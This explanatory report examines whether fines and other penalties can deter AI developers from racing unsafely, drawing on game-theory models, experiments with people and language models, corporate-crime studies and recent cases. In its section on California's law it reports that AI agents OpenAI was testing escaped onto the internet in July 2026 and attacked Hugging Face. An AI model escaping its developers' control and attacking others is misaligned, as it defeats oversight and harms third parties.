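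In the baseline, each developer spends 50% of its computing power on this research, and the developers go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit that maximised the developers' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to a race at that speed, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the absolute figures.

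If one developer alone slows to the pace of the common limit, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common limit achieves. A penalty that reaches only one company or country would have the same weakness even if it deterred its target completely. This strongly supports binding the rivals too.

A penalty can also make every developer comply with a safety rule and still reduce risk less than the regulator expected. Suppose the law makes every developer raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, and all of them comply. Because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous, they raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, whereas the same safety work with a common speed limit would reduce it to 4%.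 Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no penalties and no speed limit, and concludes that the accord's audits could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

On Gan's figures, a month gained is worth 2.75% of everything a developer expects to own at the end, mostly because it improves the chance of winning. A charge on speed would have to take back nearly all of that to hold developers to the pace of the common limit. For a developer expecting to own $500 billion, the charge would be about $13 billion for each month gained. The heaviest fine in the July version of the FRONTIER Act comes to about $300 million a month.

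The required charge would be smaller if being early mattered less. When Gan halved the effect of a head start on the chance of winning, research's share of computing power fell to 8% and the chance of catastrophe fell to 49%. Doubling the effect raised research's share to 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. So it matters a great deal whether the sceptics are right that a lead brings only a modest advantage.

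The chance of catastrophe again rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four. However, each added developer brings its own computing power, so total resources grow too.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a reason to think that a developer may need a penalty even if it fears a disaster. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy an AI system, and a failure by either ruins both.

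Suppose the system would be worth $1 trillion to the winner and nothing to the loser. It costs $100 billion to deploy and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each player $10 trillion. On average, the player that deploys it loses $1.3 trillion:

0.8 × $1 trillion − 0.2 × $10 trillion − $0.1 trillion = −$1.3 trillion.

The player that waits while its rival deploys the same system loses $2 trillion. Deploying first is therefore better by $700 billion, even though it also carries a large expected loss. If the catastrophe cost $100 trillion, the difference would still be $700 billion, because the player faces the same danger whichever side deploys. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, finding that above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative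 expected value.

A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys does not cancel out. Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. If they were certain to lose the deposit, it would have to exceed $700 billion to deter them in this example. Tan's formula, however, multiplies the penalty by the chance of a failure, which would raise the required deposit to $3.5 trillion. This difference is a strong reason to penalise deploying without a certificate rather than the failure itself.

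Tan calculates that a penalty large enough to make each player act in both players' interests would be twice the loss each would suffer in the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit that much, and that a leader might still rationally forfeit the deposit for total dominance. Tan thinks smaller deposits would help, especially if the winner also had to share the prize.

The danger cancels out only because someone deploys the system now whether or not the developer waits. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, or give researchers time to make the system safer, fear of a catastrophe can restrain a developer without a penalty. Fudenberg and Koh found pacing stable at high disaster rates because the firms in their model could slow the whole frontier.

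### When unsafe habits spread

Companies may also copy whatever seems to work for others instead of calculating their best reply. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which strategies spread this way. Developers compete in pairs, and the first to complete W steps wins a prize, B. In each round, a safe developer spends a small amount on safety and advances one step, while an unsafe one spends nothing and advances s steps. The two also share a small benefit each round in proportion to their speed. An unsafe winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance is p for a developer that was unsafe throughout, and proportionally lower for one that was unsafe only some of the time.

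When the prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, two thresholds decide the outcome:

- Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn more per round unless p is above 1 − 1/s.
- An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

If s is 1.5, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of a setback makes developers act safely without a regulator. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by acting safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Below 33%, the developers themselves do better by taking the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle range, but their measure of welfare covers only the developers. A setback that injured the public would justify regulation at lower risks too.

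The model penalises an unsafe developer that is caught by removing its benefit for that round. In the example of a short race, an unsafe developer competing with a safe one earns the equivalent of 150 from the prize in every round and only 2.4 from the round itself, so this penalty hardly matters. In a race of a million steps instead of a hundred, the prize is worth only 0.015 a round, and the same penalty can change behaviour. A small fixed penalty therefore fails when a large prize is close, as the argument against penalties implies, but it can work when the prize is far away.

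### Sanctions that slow the offender

In a later study, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) gave safe developers a way to slow down an unsafe rival, such as reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Doing so also slows down the safe developers.

Suppose a sanction slows each side by one step per round. The unsafe developer then advances half a step per round instead of 1.5, and the safe one stops. The unsafe developer still wins, but a 100-step race takes it 198 rounds instead of 67. With a large prize, the setback risk at which safe developers that punish outperform unsafe ones falls from 78% to about 60%. A sanction of 1.5 steps would halt both developers and lower this threshold to 33%, so safety would prevail throughout the middle range.

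Sanctions can therefore work even when they hurt the punisher as much as the offender. But this holds only if developers care about how much they earn per round. A developer that expected a decisive advantage might not mind winning more slowly if no rival could win first.

A government stop order would be more effective, because it doesn't have to slow the safe developer at all. In the same 100-step race, a regulator would only have to slow the unsafe developer by slightly more than half a step per round for the safe one to win. The study supports stopping violations but gives little support to fines, since taking away a round's earnings again made no difference.

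When the setback risk is below 33%, powerful sanctions can also suppress fast development that would have left the developers better off. Rewards that help safe developers move faster avoid this problem. In the middle range of risk, however, they generally reduce unsafe behaviour less than sanctions do, unless they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow down the giver. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

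### A fine for a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a version of this race with payoffs simple enough to calculate a fine by hand. Two companies play at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race averages nine rounds. A safe choice advances a company by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The company that is ahead at the end wins the prize, and the two split it if they are tied.

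In each round, a company earns 1 if both companies are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. The table shows a company's average total before any setback.

| The company's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/2 + 9 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | B + 21.6 | B/2 + 18 |

A company gains B/2 + 12.6 by being unsafe throughout, whether its rival is safe or unsafe. Each unsafe choice adds 1.4 to its payoff, or 12.6 over nine rounds. Being unsafe throughout also adds half the prize, B/2, because it turns a tie into a win against a safe rival and a loss into a tie against an unsafe one.

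When B is 100, as in the experiment, the expected fine must therefore exceed 62.6 whatever the rival does, so a calculation for one company would not be misleading in this version of the race. As the prize grows, the necessary expected fine approaches half of it. For a $1 trillion prize, the expected fine would have to be about $500 billion, which requires an actual fine of about $2 trillion if the chance of detection is 25%. This is ten times the fine in the earlier examples because being unsafe here raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points instead of 5.

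The possibility of a setback changes that. In the experiment, only a winner or joint winner risks losing all its earnings. The fines below apply when B is 100.

| Setback risk if always unsafe | Fine needed against a safe rival | Fine needed against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| 10% | 50.4 | 55.8 |
| 60% | None | 21.8 |
| 90% | None | 1.4 |

At a 10% risk, an expected fine of 53 would be enough to keep two safe companies safe, but not enough to make two unsafe companies change. The same penalty can therefore succeed or fail depending on what each company expects the other to do. An agreement that led both companies to start safe could make the penalty work, and a regulator could use a smaller fine if it acted before unsafe habits formed.

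### Confiscation and disqualification

Because a setback takes everything the winner has earned, the same payoffs can represent a law that confiscates an unsafe winner's earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the setback risks at which a company would switch between always being safe and always being unsafe. If these risks are treated as chances of confiscation, a company with a safe rival stays safe when the chance is above 51.5%, but a company with an unsafe rival becomes safe only when the chance is above 92.1%.

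If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, the two figures would be 50.2% and 99.0%. Confiscation deters a company whose rival is safe, however large the prize is, as in the earlier calculation for a single company. It is much weaker when the rival is already unsafe, because a company that obeys the rules then loses the race and gets almost nothing, so it may as well break them for even a small chance of keeping the prize.

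Suppose the law disqualified unsafe companies before the race ended and let a safe rival win. With a prize of 100 and an independent chance of catching each company, a company facing an unsafe rival would prefer to be safe if that chance exceeded about 45%, instead of 92%, because obeying the rules would now give it a real chance of winning. This is one of the strongest reasons to stop a violation during the race instead of taking the winner's profits afterwards.

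A fine of 7 for each unsafe round would total 63 over nine rounds, just enough to deter a company from being unsafe in every round. But against a rival that is always safe, a single unsafe round puts a company half a step ahead for good. Ignoring setbacks, that round is worth 51.4 to the company, so a fine of 7 would not deter it.

If the rival copied the company's last move, the rival could usually recover the half step in the next round. The company would then gain much from a single violation only if the race ended before the rival could respond. With the same payoffs, a fine of just over 11 a round would deter the company. A rival that can see a violation and respond to it therefore provides much of the deterrence that a penalty would, but this deterrence depends on each company being ready to act unsafely if the other does.

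### More rivals, uncertain payoffs and a different prize

The fine needed to deter unsafe development is the same against safe and unsafe rivals only because there are two companies. With three equal companies and a prize much larger than the earnings from each round, a company that is unsafe while both rivals are safe raises its share from a third of the prize to all of it, so the fine must exceed two-thirds of the prize. If both rivals are unsafe, the company gains only a third of the prize by joining them, so a fine half as large is enough. As the number of companies grows, the fine needed to keep a fully safe industry safe approaches the whole prize.

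Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that unsafe behaviour was less common when some developers had many more connections than others. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by intervening with a minority of developers. This may be useful for the wider AI industry, but the few companies at the frontier all compete directly with one another, much as in the original model.

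Both players also know the payoffs, but a regulator setting a real fine would not. If it thought the prize was 100, it might set the expected fine at 63, but deterring a company that thought the prize was 1,000 would take a fine of more than 512.6. The chance of a setback is just as uncertain. The calculations also assume that companies choose the option with the highest average payoff, but the people who run them may not. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models in the same race.

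The prize is an assumption in all these models, so they cannot settle whether the winner takes all, only how much the fine needed depends on it. If the loser in the two-player race kept 30% of the prize instead of nothing, the expected fine needed would fall from 62.6 to 32.6. If the two companies shared the prize equally whoever finished first, it would fall to 12.6 and no longer grow with the prize.

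## Whether people and companies weigh penalties as the argument assumes

The calculations of fines and the race models assume that developers weigh the gain from a violation against the penalty they expect, but real decision-makers may not. Executives who copy a rival or panic about falling behind may ignore a fine that ought to deter them. Others may obey a rule with a trivial penalty because they feel bound by the law or fear bad publicity.

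### People playing the race for money

In a July 2026 study, Fernández Domingos and Han had human volunteers play their two-player race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company. A winning company could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this grew with the company's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

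Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. The table uses results from *Humans Are More Diverse* to compare what participants did after the first round with the predictions of a model in which the most profitable strategies spread.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices by participants | Unsafe choices predicted by the model |
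|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, although the difference should matter to anyone who works out the payoffs. Against a rival who is unsafe in every round, a player at 60% earns 27.2 on average by doing the same, compared with 16.6 by starting safe and then copying the rival. At 90%, being unsafe throughout earns only 6.8, so it is better to start safe, lose the race and keep the earnings from each round.

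The 10% group acted unsafely more often, which suggests that participants did not ignore risk completely. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers then searched the data for other explanations, so the remaining findings are more tentative. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafely half the time would then do so about 65% to 70% of the time.

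Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each extra step a participant was ahead cut their odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter. That effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Participants who picked riskier gambles in a separate task, which measured attitudes to risk, were no more likely to play unsafely.

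### How a setback differs from a legal penalty

If developers behave like these participants, increasing an already severe penalty may achieve little once a rival starts breaking the rules. A regulator might do better to prevent the first violation or give each developer good evidence that its rivals are complying.

However, no authority imposed the setback in the experiment. An unsafe choice broke no law and hurt nobody outside the game, so participants had little moral reason to avoid making one. They also saw their exact risk on the screen, whereas a company has to guess how likely a regulator is to find a violation. Participants who lost the race could not suffer the setback, but a company can be fined even if it loses.

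The stakes were tiny too. The prize was worth £2, and nobody could earn more than £5 on top of a fixed £2 fee. A company that might lose its licence would pay lawyers to study the risk, so companies may calculate more carefully than participants who had almost nothing to lose. Their leaders could still overreact to a rival's progress.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, had AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices 22% and 33% of the time, respectively. Humans did so 56% of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%.

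In a statistical analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. For two of the Gemini models, the best predictor was the assigned level of risk, which had made little difference to people.

We can learn very little from these results about how companies respond to penalties. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it made unsafe choices about 6% of the time if the prompt gave its imaginary executive a low appetite for risk, about 63% of the time if the prompt gave the executive a high one, and about 20% of the time if the prompt didn't describe the executive's appetite for risk. A model may also play without understanding the game. In a separate audit, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The experiment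 would be more relevant if developers let AI systems decide when to release a product.

### Research on corporate crime

Studies of real companies provide more direct evidence. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, inspections and punishments aimed at companies and their managers. Punishment tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and some interventions seemed to increase offending. Older and less rigorous studies found stronger effects.

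Two years later, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 results from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulation significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, alongside other interventions. A handbook chapter, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), concludes that fines seem to work only in the short term and only when very high.

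These weak results could occur even if companies do weigh penalties. Simpson and colleagues point out that corporate offenders generally run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. Even a company that calculated perfectly would ignore such penalties.

### Pollution that pays

In *Profiting from Pollution*, the law professor Nathan Atkinson (2023) tested whether penalties outweigh the gains from violating the Clean Air Act. He examined civil cases that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had brought under the act against power plants, refineries and other large industrial sites. Using the agency's own method, he estimated how much each company had saved by complying late and compared that with the penalty.

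In 36% of cases, the company still profited after paying the fine. Small violations tended to draw relatively large fines, but almost all the largest violations were profitable.

In 2015, for example, the mining company ASARCO settled a case over its copper smelter in Arizona. The settlement required it to spend an estimated $150 million on pollution controls it should have had since 2005. It also paid a $4.5 million penalty and $9 million for local projects. Atkinson estimated that ASARCO gained at least $32.5 million from the delay, which left a profit of at least $19 million after the penalty and the local projects.

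Atkinson found that in every case where the violation was profitable, the EPA had the authority to demand a larger penalty and its own policy called for one. The maximum fine for a single violation was as much as $101,439 a day, or about $37 million a year, but the most any company in the study paid was $24 million in total, including local projects. A law with very large fines for AI developers could fail in the same way if officials settled for much less.

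The study cannot show how many companies the law deterred, because it covers only those that the EPA took to court. The fact that a violation turned out to be profitable also doesn't prove that managers planned it that way. Atkinson also discusses an earlier study of toxic emissions by the chemical company DuPont, which found that, judged in advance, polluting was worthwhile if the chance of detection was below 19%. In the cases Atkinson studied himself, many violations were profitable even after they were detected.

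### Pirated books

AI developers have already taken legal risks to obtain data. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion, so the settlement equaled about 0.8% of its value.

Judge William Alsup had ruled that training AI on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He wrote that Anthropic had preferred piracy to what Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books lawfully. Anthropic pointed out that the ruling had approved its training method, and said the settlement resolved only older claims. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

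On these facts, the shortcut looks cheap in hindsight, though the company could not have known it would be. The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, and copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The theoretical maximum was therefore about $72 billion, or almost 40% of the company's value. Before the authors sued, Anthropic had also started buying and scanning printed books. This suggests that legal risk can change a developer's methods, but in this case only after the company had used the pirated copies.

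### Gas turbines without permits

Building before obtaining a permit is closer to the violation in the argument, because the company gains time. The best-documented case involves Colossus 2, a data centre project of Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the project's power supply in Southaven, Mississippi. It alleged that the company installed and ran 27 gas turbines in the last five months of 2025 without the required air permits (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*).

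By late October the court had not decided whether xAI had broken the law. The company and Mississippi's environmental regulator had treated its gas turbines as temporary, mobile equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a much higher number of turbines, based on emails from regulators.

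Mississippi has separately accused SpaceXAI of starting construction without water permits. The company told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). The state was seeking $25,000 a day and the company wanted a single settlement, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (2026).

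That is far less than the cost of waiting. The data centre cost $20 billion, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). As a rule of thumb, the EPA assumes that a company earns 5% a year on money it does not have to spend. At that rate, leaving $20 billion of buildings and equipment idle would cost about $2.7 million a day, more than 100 times the daily penalty, not counting any effect on the race.

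If a court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation of federal air pollution law, the maximum fine in Atkinson's study would also come to about $2.7 million a day. But the federal government has sided with the company. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, and the judge refused on 19 October. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department then sought a declaration that it could end the case itself.

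Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such lawsuits a last resort for communities when regulators fail to act. Other developers could reasonably conclude from this case that a company with the government's support may never have to pay a fine, even if the law allows a large one.

### Compliance with California's law

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, so its record is short. The most specific public accusation comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the AI industry, which claims that OpenAI broke the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

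The dispute concerns a framework that OpenAI published in May. In it, the company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of their tiers.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the later models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the May document explained how its practices met legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older policy does not cover loss of control.

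If the accusation is correct, the maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million. But the case doesn't fit the argument against penalties very well. Publishing the tiers would probably have taken a few days, so leaving them out gained OpenAI little in the race. A company that weighed the fine carefully might have published them. OpenAI may have read the law differently. A calculated violation would be more likely if a high tier would have forced OpenAI to delay a release.

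California is also still working out what to expect from companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list basic open questions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how the state should sort incident reports.

SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident so far, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

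California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks. The state wants an injunction as well as money. An injunction that restricted OpenAI's testing could delay the company, which a fine under SB 53 would not.

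### Anthropic's promise to pause

Developers also make safety promises that carry no legal penalty. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

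By that explanation, Anthropic behaved like the participants who became less careful after a rival took a risk. The decision also fits a simple calculation, since Anthropic would have lost its position by pausing and faced no fine for breaking its promise. We therefore can't tell from the decision which motive mattered more. SB 53 might not have prevented it, because the law requires developers to follow their published frameworks but also lets them revise those frameworks.

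### When developers accepted a delay

Developers have sometimes delayed a release without the threat of a large fine. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the industry. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. No law had required the company to wait, and the delay may have cost it far more than any current fine would.

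In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and clearer privacy information. The order worked quickly, but it affected one national market and did not interrupt the training of new models. At the American government's request, OpenAI agreed to begin GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, which delayed the full release until July. No federal statute required this, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons to agree.

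Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research and its six-week postponement of a training run are harder to explain as a response to punishment. Anthropic made both decisions while it was ahead, when waiting was less likely to make it lose the race. A company that was behind might not have waited.

### Publicity

A small penalty can have a large effect if many people hear about it. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace safety law, began issuing press releases about penalties above a certain amount, generally $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below the cutoff. The fines were almost the same, but after a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry complied much better. Johnson estimated that it would take 210 inspections to improve compliance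 as much as one press release did.

Publicity does not always work this well. Atkinson cites research that found no meaningful reputational penalty for companies that broke environmental laws. The difference may arise because workplace hazards threaten the employees a company needs to keep, while pollution mostly affects outsiders.

AI developers depend heavily on a small number of skilled researchers, so bad publicity may affect them more than it affects a refinery. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Within days, although no regulator had imposed a fine, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements. But changing those agreements did not slow OpenAI's research, and it is much less certain that publicity alone could make a developer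 give up a lead.
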